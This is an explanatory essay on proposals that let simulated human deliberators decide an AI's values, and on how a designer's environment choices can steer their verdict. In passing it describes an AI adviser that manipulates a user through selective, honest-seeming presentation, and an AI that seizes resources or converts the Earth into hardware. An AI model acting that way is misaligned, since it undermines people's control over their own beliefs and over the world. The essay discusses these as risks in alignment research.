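# How the Design of a Simulated Deliberation Shapes the Values It Returns

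## Proposals that let simulated people decide an AI's values

Indirect normativity, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an approach to choosing the goals of a powerful AI. The AI's builders specify a process that would find the right values and set the AI to pursue whatever that process would find, rather than listing the values directly. In one branch of the approach, the process is a long deliberation by simulated people. These deliberators copy or represent actual people (the originals), but have far more time and computing power to think about what matters than any actual person. The AI receives their conclusion (the verdict) as its goal or as guidance.

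Before a simulated deliberation starts, its designer must choose the environment: the question, the reading matter, the tools, the institutions, the way to settle disputes, the stopping rule that makes a verdict final, and whether to tell the deliberators that they live in a simulation. Four proposals, the earliest from 2004, show how much of this environment has been specified and how much has been left for later.

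### Why not write the values down

Value-loading means getting particular values into an AI as its goals, whether or not anyone intends it. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) gives the standard account of why the obvious method, writing the values in directly, looks hopeless. No programmer can list every situation an AI might meet and the right response to each, because anything much more complicated than tic-tac-toe has too many possible states. The programmer therefore needs a general rule. The usual candidate is a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible world, and the AI picks the action with the highest expected utility.

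If the programmer wants the number to track happiness, they must ultimately define happiness in terms of mathematical operations and memory addresses, because programming languages have no built-in term for it. A definition such as "enjoyment of our human potential" only replaces one undefined phrase with another. Bostrom thinks people underrate this difficulty for the same reason they underrate the difficulty of seeing. Finding the pepper jar in the kitchen feels effortless because we don't notice the work our brains are doing.

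Part of this argument is out of date, because current AI models learn the ordinary meaning of "happiness" from text without anyone defining it for them. But Bostrom expected a superintelligence (a machine intellect far beyond the human level) to understand what people mean. He doubted that anyone could make it care about that meaning rather than some other reading of the words it was given.

Short lists of principles also leave out most human drives. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) points out that human psychology contains hundreds of them. If there were 245, a programmer who wrote ten commandments for an AI would transfer, at best, rough versions of ten drives, and the AI would then override the other 235. It might, for example, keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty.

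Even with better engineering, nobody would know which values to write into an AI. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so, as Bostrom notes, most philosophers must be wrong. Parisians in the sixteenth century burned cats for entertainment, and slavery was lawful in the American South a little over 150 years ago. Present-day morality probably contains errors too, and permanently fixing an AI's values today would preserve them. Even someone who settled on hedonism, the theory that only pleasure is good and only pain is bad, would have to decide whether pleasures can cancel pains and whether two exact copies of a happy brain state count twice.

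Bostrom illustrates the alternative with a sealed envelope. Someone writes down a set of values and seals them inside, and the AI is given the goal of realizing whatever values the text describes. In the proposals below, the simulated deliberators write that text. The AI cannot see it, but can guess that it is more likely to mention injustice and suffering than to demand that every lake be covered with plastic bags. The AI also has good reason to find out more before it does anything drastic.

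### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, published his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), through a nonprofit now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He begins with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond he wants is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box B Fred's volition, because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. CEV extends this idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions.

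The AI starts with what it knows about everyone now alive, which might be a complete readout of each person's brain or only an approximate model, and with everything else it knows about the world. It works out what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. Yudkowsky tracks the result's "spread" (how unpredictable it is), "muddle" (how much it contradicts itself), and "distance" (how hard it would be to explain to the person as she is today).

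In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI acts where the extrapolated wishes of many people agree. It weighs the strength and clarity of wishes as well as their number, so a strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity can offset a weak, muddled one of 60%. Blocking an outcome takes less agreement than steering the world towards one. If the extrapolation proves too chaotic to predict, the AI calls a programmer or shuts down. Otherwise, the process works out what program humanity would want to run. It may then replace itself with that program, which need not be an AI.

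Yudkowsky required the environment to be social. He did not want to extrapolate the person someone would become "alone in a padded cell", partly because he counted on company to make people nicer. He also insisted on starting with humanity as a group. A version that served each individual's volition separately would need permanent rules for how individuals affect one another, and the programmers would have to get those rules right the first time.

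He left much else open. He calls the procedure that turns a brain into a volition "something complicated". He does not describe how the extrapolated people meet, what they learn first or how long they go on growing up. He could not decide whether the plan needs a Last Judge, a person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. Within two days of writing his rules for weighing agreement, he had second thoughts about them, because it is hard to use compromise to remove rules that require it.

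He acknowledged that different reasonable starting points might lead to different end points, each good by its own standards, and wrote that "the programmers' choices will make huge differences". He found this acceptable if the result was a good place to live and the programmers had tried not to favour themselves.

Others may be harder to satisfy, because much of CEV's appeal is that rivals can all accept it. Bostrom imagines a member of the Taliban and a Swedish humanist who both accept it, each expecting that humanity would come to share his or her view under better conditions. Both agree to the words "if we knew more", but they would disagree about what people should study. The Taliban member's better conditions include more time studying scripture, while the humanist would presumably choose other reading.

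### Christiano's room with a computer

Paul Christiano, later known for his work on training AI from human feedback, precisely defines a goal for an AI in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012). He did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first exact goal that would not obviously end in disaster if an AI pursued it without any restrictions.

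The construction, as Bostrom summarizes it, starts with a mathematical description of one person's brain. An emulation, meaning a running computer model of that brain, would supply the description, but the technology might not be ready in time. Christiano therefore proposes collecting gigabytes of data on the brain's inputs and outputs, then defining the brain as the simplest mathematical model that reproduces all the data. Nobody has to find that model, because the construction only requires a definition that specifies it.

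The proposal then specifies the environment, a virtual room with a terminal connected to an idealized computer with as much memory and speed as anyone could want. The goal, U, is whatever the modelled person outputs after working in that room.

Bostrom describes U as a utility function written by the person inside. Christiano meant a single number that the AI tries to maximize. The AI's conduct can affect this number, even though the calculation is fixed, because the people inside can use their unlimited computer to simulate the AI and the world around it, watch what it does, and set the number accordingly.

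Christiano expected the person to begin by making her surroundings pleasant and building a community to work with, made up of copies of herself or of other people. The proposal is elegant because the designer supplies very little and the deliberators build the rest. This also makes the outcome depend heavily on one person's first few decisions, since her choices about her surroundings shape her later choices. Someone who can create any companion she likes may also never start the assignment.

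The little that the designer does supply also has moral content. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) gives the example of hunger. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model, but having suffered is part of what makes people care about the suffering of others, which is a reason to keep it in. The post concludes that Christiano's value choices are "hidden in implementation decisions". This is a plausibility argument, and the post allows that the right values might be so obvious that nearly any process would find them. Still, the example shows that a modeller cannot rely on technical grounds alone to decide whether to include hunger.

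Christiano's related work has the same gap. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, he imagines a person who has a couple of days to answer a question and can put further questions to a function, J, while she works. Her answers, R[J], should be at least as good as J's own, since she can consult J as often as she likes. If R[J] is the same as J, more reflection changes nothing and she has reached an equilibrium. Christiano notes that the outcome also depends on "me and my environment", and holds both fixed. That is a fair simplification in a definition, but a designer has to choose the environment, and an equilibrium reached in one environment may not be an equilibrium in another.

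He later had his own doubts about the 2012 version. People in such a strange situation, which they would soon notice was hypothetical, might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from people in ordinary life. He moved towards definitions that rely on the judgment of people living in the real world under their AI's protection.

### Predicting a verdict without running the deliberation

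Christiano's proposal does not need an unlimited computer to exist, because the AI only has to estimate what the person in the room would conclude. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody can count these primes, but their number is well defined, and some facts about it are easy to state, such as that it exceeds a million.

Bostrom gives the general formula for an AI that pursues values it has to guess at. In words:

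expected value of an action = the sum, over all possible worlds, of (probability of the world, given the action) × (the sum, over all candidate utility functions, of the probability that this function is the right one × the score it gives that world)

When a simulated deliberation decides an AI's values, the right values are the ones in its verdict, and the AI can act on its estimate of that verdict without simulating anybody. Say an AI considers razing a town to build a data center, which is worth 1 unit on any plausible verdict. The AI puts 90% on a verdict that counts the loss of the town as 100 units, and 10% on a verdict that gives the town no value. The plan then has an expected value of 0.9 × (1 − 100) + 0.1 × 1, or −89, so the AI leaves the town alone.

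The proposal depends on the AI making decent guesses about the verdict before it does something irreversible. Christiano hoped that an AI as clever as people could work out whatever people can work out about the deliberation, or else ask them. But an AI that is just as clever may lack information that people have. Suppose the definition contained a cryptographic hash of the brain data, from which nobody could feasibly recover the original, along with an instruction to first recover the data by trying every possibility. The verdict would be mathematically the same. People who know where the hash came from could still be sure that the verdict would condemn torture, but an AI given only the formula would have no way to tell.

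The AI is also free to run the deliberation rather than just predict its outcome. If prediction required a detailed simulation, the AI might seize enormous resources to run it, and the simulated people might be capable of suffering. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such minds "mind crime". He expects a well-built AI to avoid mind crime because the people deliberating would probably condemn it.

### The insulated goal-program

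In a proposal by Tamsin Leake, a researcher at the alignment group Orthogonal, the AI does run the deliberation, which takes the form of a program. The proposal, called the insulated goal-program, divides the problem into two jobs: building an AI whose only goal is to run that program unaltered, and designing a program worth running.

"Insulated" means that the program is separated from the AI. The AI gains nothing by tampering, since a tampered program would not be the one it has to run, so the people inside can work without having to outwit a superintelligence. The simplest way to insulate the program is to make it fully deterministic, with no input from outside. Leake would prefer to allow one input, a record of the world as it was before the AI changed it. The record matters because the AI would turn everything it could reach, including the Earth, into hardware for the program. Humanity,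 or at least its values, would survive inside the program. Leake openly accepts this outcome, but many people would object to it no matter how well the deliberation went.

Leake lists components for building the program. They include "ems", which are emulated people, and "elves", which are neural networks or other software that approximate human values or skills when emulations are unavailable or too likely to suffer. Ems and elves can meet in collaborative environments, which range from a shared programming workspace to a full virtual world. "Utopia infrastructure" would let them live together well, perhaps forever. Program searches look through possible programs for worlds or models that meet some criterion, and observer programs let an em or an elf inspect the results and sometimes edit them. The components also include a simulated Earth and a copy of the internet, as sources for reconstructing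 people.

Leake sketches a few ways to combine the parts. In one, a group of simulated researchers gets a very long time to work out how to align an AI. In another, elves sort endlessly through candidate worlds and keep only those that look good. Elves might also use the copy of the internet to reconstruct ems, who would then take over the research. Any of these designs could include a layer of overseers who could abort or change the plan. Depending on the design, the output may be a solution that the researchers hand over or a good world that keeps running inside the program.

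Leake presents these suggestions as naive first attempts. They include a shared workspace, but Leake doesn't explain what people do there when they disagree. Leake counts it as an advantage that engineers could test many of the parts one at a time. They could test whether the workspace crashes, but they would need a different kind of test to find out whether it favours the most talkative researcher.

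### The question-answer counterfactual interval

In Leake's other proposal, the question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI), the deliberator is a real person, whom Leake calls Cindy, working at a real desk instead of in a virtual room.

Cindy's computer generates a gigabyte of random data, which is so unlikely to occur anywhere else that it identifies one place and one moment in the history of the universe. Cindy, who understands the scheme, then spends a fixed interval at the computer and leaves a file as her answer. Later the AI gets a goal defined by what Cindy would have written if the gigabyte had contained a real message, such as "what should the utility function be?"

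She is unlikely to solve that in one sitting, but she does not have to. Her answer can be a mathematical expression that depends on what Cindy would write in reply to another message, which can contain her notes so far. The next Cindy continues from those notes, remembering nothing else, and the chain can be any length. Readers have compared this to HCH, which *Humans consulting HCH* defines as a person who answers questions with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates that same person equipped with the same machine.

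Leake and Persson have written QACI out as mathematics. They begin with a range of hypotheses about physics, each of which generates a universe. Within each universe they look for pairs of programs, one that extracts the gigabyte from a description of the world and one that puts a different gigabyte in the same place and returns the altered world. Simpler and faster pairs count for more. The altered world then runs forward until Cindy's answer appears. The answer carries a cryptographic signature computed partly from the question, which keeps an unrelated file from passing as a reply.

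The answer must be a mathematical function that scores each action open to the AI between 0 and 1. Christiano had argued earlier, in *Indirect decision theory*, for judging actions this way instead of whole worlds, because worlds are so vast that a person might have to become someone quite different before she could evaluate one, while actions are "close to home". Leake and Persson combine the scores from all their hypotheses, and the AI makes its best guess at an action that would score well. They have not decided how to combine the scores, but the options include a plain average and a bargaining procedure that would make threats less effective.

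QACI uses Cindy's existing surroundings, so the designer doesn't have to invent an environment, but those surroundings still affect the result. Whatever is on her desk, whoever drops in and whatever she can look up during the interval all become part of the deliberation, millions of times over if the chain is long. So do accidents. One Cindy might go for a walk and get hit by a truck, and another might drop a coffee cup on the keyboard and send nonsense along the chain. Leake suggests putting slightly different versions of each question to a thousand Cindys and having a neural network screen out garbled or missing replies. This would catch the nonsense from the keyboard, but someone would have to choose the filter, which would then determine which answers count.

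### What the authors settled and what they left open

None of the four proposals includes a working method for making an AI pursue the goal that the proposal defines. Bostrom described having an AI learn its values this way as a research program, not an available technique. The proposals also differ in how fully they specify the simulated environment.

| Proposal | Deliberators | Settled | Left open |
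|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone now alive, as the AI extrapolates them | They develop in company; blocking an outcome takes less agreement than steering towards one (a rule Yudkowsky soon doubted) | The method of extrapolation, how far to take it, whether a Last Judge checks the result |
| Christiano's 2012 formalization | One modelled person, plus anyone she creates | A room, a terminal, an unlimited computer | Who she is, which helpers she builds, how her community governs itself |
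| Insulated goal-program | Emulations, software stand-ins or both | No interference from the AI; a kit of possible parts | Which parts to use, who takes part, how they reach a decision |
| QACI | One user, many times over | The opening question, the length of the messages, a user who knows the scheme | Who she is, what surrounds her, how to filter and combine answers |

Anyone who wanted to carry out one of these plans would have to fill in the last column, and would face choices about:

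- the question, the information the deliberators start with and the order in which they meet it
- the tools and AI advisers they can use
- who deliberates with whom, and under what institutions
- how they settle disagreements
- when they stop, and what they may remember until then
- whether they know that they live in a simulation

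## How a design choice becomes a value in the verdict

The choices on that list look like engineering or housekeeping, yet any of them could change what the deliberators conclude. A short formula helps to separate the designer's part in the result from everybody else's:

V = f(p, e, s)

V is the verdict, p is the deliberators as they are when the simulation starts, e is the environment, and s is chance, such as who speaks first at a meeting. The function f is the whole course of the deliberation. Nobody could write f out, but the formula shows that the relevant comparison is between verdicts reached by the same people in different environments.

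An environment is admissible if an informed person could defend it without appealing to the verdict it produces. Keeping the deliberators awake for a week would probably affect their ethics, but no designer could defend it. A designer who arranges the philosophy shelf in chronological order can say that later authors answer earlier ones. Stocking the library only with utilitarians, on the grounds that utilitarianism is true, is inadmissible because that defence appeals to the verdict. Hidden influence is a difference in the verdict that comes from choosing one admissible environment over another, with p held fixed, when nobody presents that choice as a choice of values.

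Separating p, e and s takes some care. If a designer copies people but removes their hunger, the removal belongs to e, because p covers only what the designer left unchanged. Chance, s, matters because if one environment returns each of two verdicts half the time, a different verdict from a single run in a second environment may be luck. In a deterministic program, such as Leake's insulated goal-program, "chance" is a list of random numbers that someone supplied. A designer who tries several lists and keeps the one with the best ending has made s part of the environment.

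### Thirty-two environments

Suppose the deliberators must decide how an AI should weigh people alive now against people who may live later. Verdict A gives priority to the living, and verdict B counts everyone equally. The designer has five yes-or-no choices left to make:

- whether the deliberators read about present-day poverty before they read about future generations
- whether they meet in small groups
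- whether they vote by secret ballot
- whether an AI summarizes the reading for them
- whether they must finish within a thousand years

Each of the five questions has two easily defended answers, so there are 2⁵ = 32 admissible environments. Suppose that, ignoring chance, 20 of them return A and 12 return B. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic would work the same way with real ones.

A designer who makes all five choices by tossing a coin gets B 37.5% of the time, while one who wants B and can predict the results gets it every time by picking one of the 12 combinations that produce it. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) provides a unit for this difference, which *Superintelligence* and the other proposals do not. He divides the number of possible outcomes by the number that an agent would like at least as much as the one it got, then takes the base-2 logarithm.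 For the designer who wants B, this is log₂(32/12), or about 1.4 bits of steering. A designer who wanted A would need only 0.7 bits, because A was already the more likely verdict.

Five yes-or-no choices supply at most 5 bits, enough to reach a verdict that only one environment in 32 returns. Real designs involve many more choices. Forty yes-or-no choices would supply up to 40 bits, enough to single out one environment in about a trillion, although the designer would still have to find it.

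Readers cannot tell from the total which design choice affected the verdict. Suppose A wins in 14 of the 16 environments where poverty comes first, but in only 6 of the 16 where future generations come first. Reading order then changes A's chances by 50 percentage points, from 87.5% to 37.5%. A designer who puts future generations first and leaves the other four choices to the coin gives B a 62.5% chance of winning, compared with 37.5% if the coin decided all five.

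Averages can also hide the effect of a design choice. For example, A might win in 10 of 16 environments with secret ballots and in 10 of the same 16 with a show of hands. The average effect of secrecy is zero, but it may have changed the verdict from A to B in four environments and from B to A in four others. A designer who knows which environments change in which direction can still use secrecy to steer the verdict.

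The number of bits depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), which compares several such measures, assumes a default distribution of the outcomes one would expect if the agent did nothing or did some standard thing. In this example, the coin tosses provide the default. If every designer put poverty first out of habit, B would turn up in only 2 of 16 environments, and a designer who secured it would have exerted 3 bits instead of 1.4. Bits measure how unlikely a result was, not how much it matters, so a single bit could decide the fate of everyone not yet born.

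Actually letting the coin decide would take the designer's preferences out of the result, but the AI would still get A or B because of a reading order, and the originals would have no more reason to accept it.

### Who can see the steering

Designers can steer the verdict on purpose, without knowing it, or because they can't avoid it. The influence is hidden from different people in each case.

In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a good example of deliberate steering. Corrigibility roughly means that an AI helps its users and leaves them in control. In Armstrong's example, an ageing billionaire asks his valet for the family photo albums while he decides how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't have time to look at everything, so the valet can change the will without faking any pictures, by putting a few charming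 ones of one grandnephew on top.

A designer who can predict verdicts knows how her choices will affect the result. The deliberators see the reading list but not the reason for its order, and the originals may see only the verdict. If she picks one of the 12 environments that return B because she wants B, reviewers who inspect the finished design will have trouble detecting her motive, because each of the 12 has a respectable defence.

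Christiano, replying to Armstrong, proposed roughly that a user could check an AI by asking what it is trying to achieve in a conversation. If it answers that it wants the user to believe X, the user can object. If it conceals that aim, it has to tell an increasingly elaborate lie as the user asks more questions. Wei Dai, another writer on AI safety, responded by describing an adviser that has nothing to conceal. It offers to set out the main arguments for and against X and answers every question honestly. But it overrates certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to make them clear also make them very convincing, so the user ends up believing something false.

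A human designer can make the same mistake. She may arrange the ethics reading in the order she studied it, which seems natural to her because it led to her own views. Nobody, including her, then sees the influence. Asking about her motives won't reveal it, because her motives are fine.

Armstrong also describes a case where the valet cannot avoid steering the billionaire. The billionaire wants to leave his fortune to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to educate him. The valet could stress low administrative costs, animals, health, or the needs of people close to home. Each of these fits the billionaire's existing ideas, and each would leave him with somewhat different values.

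The valet could ask him more questions first, which would help but not remove the difficulty. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research showing that people's stated preferences vary with how they are asked, for instance whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. They conclude that eliciting a preference influences how it forms. If no environment is neutral, every designer faces the valet's difficulty to some degree.

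A designer who understands this knows that she is influencing the verdict, though she may not know in which direction. She can disclose her choice to the originals before the simulation starts, and to the deliberators. Other people can then argue with it as a choice of values, though it still influences the verdict. If she calls the same choice a technical default, she hides its influence from both groups.

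### Influence that nobody should want to remove

Telling Yudkowsky's Fred which box holds the diamond would change his choice, and nobody would call that manipulation. Suppose some deliberators believe that fish feel nothing, then find good evidence in the library that fish feel pain. If they change their verdict on fishing, the designer who stocked the library has influenced the AI's values, and she was right to do so. She could not influence deliberators who reached the same verdict whatever they read, but they could not learn anything either.

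So a designer needs to know which influences are legitimate, rather than try to remove them all, and this is hard to judge for someone those influences have already shaped. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen found this problem in his own education. In 1961 he chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school, more or less on a whim. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, the idea that some statements are true purely because of what their words mean, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Yet both groups knew the same arguments. In the formula's terms, Cohen had reason to think that the same p in a different e would have produced a different V.

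Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, asks when a discovery like Cohen's should shake a person's confidence. She imagines an experiment in which people watch a video and then read data on whether pets help chronically ill old people. Afterwards they learn that half of them saw a version with subliminal cues that pushed them towards one reading of the data. A participant who found the data convincing cannot just assume she saw the version without cues, since there is a 50% chance that she didn't. The experimenter can assume that she herself wasn't primed, because although she might have been at some point, she has no particular reason to think so.

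Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it does not rest on that belief or on the arguments for it. So Cohen may not conclude that Oxford is the better school because the distinction is sound and Harvard would have taught him otherwise. He could stay confident if he knew of a separate fault at Harvard, such as a professor so charismatic that students adopted his opinions wholesale.

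The same goes for deliberators who reach verdict A and then learn that 12 other environments with no visible flaws return B. If there is a right answer, some of the 32 environments lead people to a wrong one. The A group cannot exempt its own environments from this doubt by pointing out that B is false.

Two limits of the principle matter more in a simulation than in graduate school. First, Vavova applies it to Cohen on the assumption that there is a fact of the matter about the distinction. If there are no such facts about values, A and B may both be free of error, and the A group has nothing to correct, but it also has little to say to someone who asks why the AI should get A. Second, the principle does not ask people to revise a belief if all their other beliefs rest on it, because they have no independent ground from which to assess it. Deliberators who have spent a thousand years in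 a designed environment might come close to this, since the more thoroughly the designer has shaped them, the fewer independent beliefs they have for checking her influence.

Yarandi's *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* describes "gray cases", in which learning about an irrelevant influence on a belief causes worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the person still has a reason to do something in response. A split of 20 to 12 looks like a gray case. Discarding A because of the split would be rash, but so would handing A to a powerful AI before finding out what caused it.

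### Tests for legitimate influence

The most practical test would be a list of forbidden methods. Armstrong thinks an AI could plausibly learn to recognize and avoid trickery, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information, but that this would be pointless if the AI could convince anyone of anything in a pleasant one-hour conversation. The photo albums are also a problem for the list. The valet tells no lies, and if the way he stacks the albums counts as "slanted", someone has to define an unslanted stack.

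Armstrong concludes that one has to judge by outcomes, comparing what a person has come to value with some idealized version of what she should value. That test doesn't help here, because a designer who already knew what the deliberators ought to conclude could put it in Bostrom's sealed envelope and skip the simulation. Armstrong allows that a range of acceptable outcomes might be enough. Such a range would exclude a verdict in favour of torture, but it would probably include both A and B.

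Openness seems more promising, since much manipulation relies on concealment. But deliberators who know that reading order affects people may still be unable to correct for it because, as Vavova notes, people generally need to know how an influence has affected them before they can do so. The evidence about fish is also no worse if nobody explains why it is in the library.

Another approach is to ask whether people feel that their new values are their own. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI models may disempower their users in real conversations, uses a similar working rule. It does not count a user's change of position as distorted values if she reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her. This rule is sensible for chats because users go back to friends, colleagues and their own second thoughts, and some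 come to regret what they were talked into. Simulated deliberators have no outside life to go back to. A thorough convert to a cult also feels that her new values are her own, so a designer who relied on this feeling would approve indoctrination if it were effective enough.

Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, reflectively endorsed, epistemically grounded, bounded against manipulation and empowering under uncertainty. These conditions are stricter than felt ownership alone, and epistemic grounding would exclude a cult that teaches falsehoods. They are harder to apply to reading order, because both groups of deliberators could be coherent, well informed and happy with their conclusions. A ban on manipulation cannot settle the case, because the dispute is about whether the order manipulated them.

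A simulation allows one more test, which Cohen could never have used. The designer can put the same people through a different environment, or have an AI predict what would happen, and then show each group the other's work. The designer can then ask each group whether it still stands by its verdict, and why.

The test gives the right answer in the fish case. Deliberators who never saw the evidence would probably change their minds after meeting a group that had, and the informed group would have no reason to change back. Reading order produces a different pattern. Since A wins 14 times with one order and 6 times with the other, at least 8 of the 16 pairs of environments that differ only in reading order must return opposite verdicts. Both groups in such a pair have read the same books by the end, so neither knows a fact that the other lacks. If each group still prefers its own verdict, or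 both begin to waver, the order probably made the difference, and the designer should not present either verdict as what these people really think.

The test can also go wrong if open-minded deliberators give way to dogmatic ones, because their change of mind would look like learning. A group that hears it is outnumbered 20 to 12 may join the majority for that reason alone. Somebody also has to decide which group presents its case first, which brings back the problem of reading order. Showing the groups each other's reasons without the tally helps, as does asking those who change their minds what changed them. A good answer is a fact that both sides accept as relevant, rather than how sure the other group seemed.

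Cult converts would also stand by their verdict, but the comparison would at least show that their reasons didn't convince people from other environments. This works only if some environment doesn't contain the cult. If all 32 designs share the same bias, every group will agree and the test won't detect the bias.

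## The question, the information and the order in which it arrives

### What the question takes for granted

The designer's influence starts with the question. In Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, Cindy might open a file containing the question "what should the utility function be?" To answer in those terms, she has to accept, before she has begun to think about values, that a single function can represent them and compare any two possible worlds.

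Many people's values may not fit a numerical scale. Suppose a deliberator can't rank a world of magnificent art against a world of close friendships. If she gives both worlds the same number, adding one good painting should put the art world ahead, since any improvement breaks a tie. If she still can't rank the two worlds after the painting is added, no assignment of numbers describes her view, and she has to change it or misreport it.

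Losses cause another mismatch. Commenting on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post by Luke Muehlhauser and crazy88, Yudkowsky points out that a loss typically hurts people about 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases them. Suppose the factor is 2, and a town would value a new forest at 10 and a new hospital at 15. If the town already has the forest, it won't clear the trees for a hospital, because it would lose 20 to gain 15. If it already has the hospital, it won't demolish the building for a forest, because it would lose 30 to gain 10. A utility function over outcomes gives each outcome one number, whatever the town started with, so no such function fits both refusals.

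Yudkowsky thinks anyone who extracts values from people has to resolve such reactions, since experimenters can use them to lead people in circles. This is a good argument for asking for a utility function, because an AI that inherited circular preferences might make a series of trades that left it where it started, losing something on each one. But deliberators can resolve these reactions in more than one way. Those who drop the extra weight on losses will choose the hospital. Others may decide that destroying a forest is worse than never planting one, and they would need a function that scores whole histories.

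Vladimir Nesov, who had once favoured a similar plan, raised a more basic doubt in the discussion of Leake's insulated goal-program. He was not sure that humanity has goals of the kind a powerful maximizer needs. Reflection has no natural end and may never produce them. Nesov thought it more likely that people will only ever have a series of improving stand-ins for their values, each reliable for the situations people can assess. An AI guided by a stand-in should optimize mildly and stay within those situations. Deliberators who agreed with Nesov would want to send back, instead of a utility function, something like "this is our best attempt, don't push it too far, and ask us again later".

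If the designer lets the deliberators choose the format of their answer, the AI has to be able to use whatever they send, and Nesov notes that nobody knows what kind of object a goal should be when one program passes it to another. Leake's design avoids this problem only in the version where a good world keeps running inside the program and no answer has to leave it.

The question also determines whose position the deliberators answer from. This caused a problem for philosophers who tried to define a person's good as whatever she would want if fully informed. Muehlhauser and crazy88 give the example of someone who wants to go to the cinema. It would be good for her to look up the session times, but her fully informed self would not want to, because she already knows them. The philosopher Peter Railton therefore asked instead what the informed self would want her actual self to want.

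In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) gives the example of an uneducated labourer whose informed self might have learned mathematics and long to tackle a difficult problem. That desire has little to do with what would make the labourer's life go well. Railton's question addresses this by letting the informed self adjust her advice, but Shemmer points out that Railton gives no rule for the adjustment. He doesn't say, for example, whether an informed self who loves expensive wine should want it for someone who can't taste the difference. Telling her to want whatever is good for that person would be circular, because the theory is supposed to define what is good for them.

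Simulated deliberators who have spent a thousand years together will also differ from the originals. If a designer asks what they want, they may describe a world that suits people like themselves. She could instead ask what they want for the originals, but then they would have to guess how much of their own development to set aside. She could defend either question without mentioning the verdict she expects from it.

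### Why "all the facts" is not one library

Next the designer has to choose what information to supply. Supplying everything sounds neutral, and the idea has a long philosophical history. Rosati (1995) calls the theories behind it "Ideal Advisor" accounts of a person's good. They differ on how much the adviser must know. Murphy (1999) notes that Henry Sidgwick and Railton require perfect or full information, while Richard Brandt requires only established facts.

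Brandt defined "good" as what a person would desire after a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, describes a person who draws on logic, publicly available evidence and the accepted science of the day, then repeatedly and vividly pictures every fact that could affect her desires. Loeb (1995) objects that if the science of the day limits which facts she can consider, a person's good depends on the date. The designer's library also has a cutoff date, and one with a cutoff of 1950 would have given deliberators little evidence about whether fish feel pain.

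Velleman's main objection concerns the word "vividly", because the same fact can be presented in different forms, which can move people differently. A famine might appear in the library as a death toll, a graph, a photograph of one starving child or a three-hour film. All of these can be accurate, and several are vivid, so an instruction to represent the facts vividly doesn't determine which desires result.

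Brandt's defender can reply that the person should see each fact in every form that affects her. This is a good reply because the forms can correct one another. A photograph of one dead child helps her grasp what a death toll means, and the death toll keeps her from forgetting the million others who died. But the designer still has to decide how many photographs to show with each statistic, and which to show first.

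In one experiment, the wording of a question strongly affected even experts' answers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. One problem described a disease that would kill 800 people. Participants could choose a program that would save 200 for certain or one with a 1/4 chance of saving everybody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. Across this problem and a similar one about a nuclear meltdown, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in deaths, but only 32% did when they were described in people saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%.

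Each participant then answered the other problem with the opposite wording. Although they had now seen both wordings, their answers shifted towards the choice that the first had favoured. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the initial difference may be reasonable, since "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200". Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect in the second problem, and that experts should have known the numbers were exact.

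### Whether one person can take it all in

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach is unworkable. He starts from the claims that people can judge some lives only by living them and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, a nun's quiet life would feel different to someone who remembered twenty years as a rock star.

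Sobel considers amnesia as a solution. The person lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all her memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life among thousands of others may be nothing like living it, so she may misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad. Even if she stays sane, her outlook will keep changing, so her advice on one day may contradict her advice on another.

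Rosati imagines the informed person with a bird's-eye view of all her possible lives. In Shemmer's summary, Rosati and Sobel object that comparing these lives would require her to occupy conflicting points of view at once, which is impossible. Rosati also suggests that an actual person might disown her informed self as somebody else. But the informed self's reactions could still have authority, she adds, if they address the concerns that made the person want a wider view.

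The strongest reply to Sobel and Rosati is that an idealised deliberation doesn't have to be infallible. *Against utilitarianism*, the essayist Gwern's outline of Sobel's argument, attributes much of the argument's force to the premise that the ideal judge must never err. Without that premise, a judge can work with incomplete information and rough comparisons, as people do when they choose between flavours of ice cream. Muehlhauser and crazy88 add that a definition of value has to be right in every case, but coherent extrapolated volition is a method for finding out what people value, so it only has to be accurate enough to lead to a good world.

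They also describe a way to avoid amnesia, inspired by Bostrom, in which many simulated versions of a person develop along different paths, then vote and trade, so no version needs to live more than one life. Yudkowsky questions whether anybody needs to live these lives. He would have a person's current values judge possible experiences from the outside. If he became addicted to heroin, for example, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason for giving him any.

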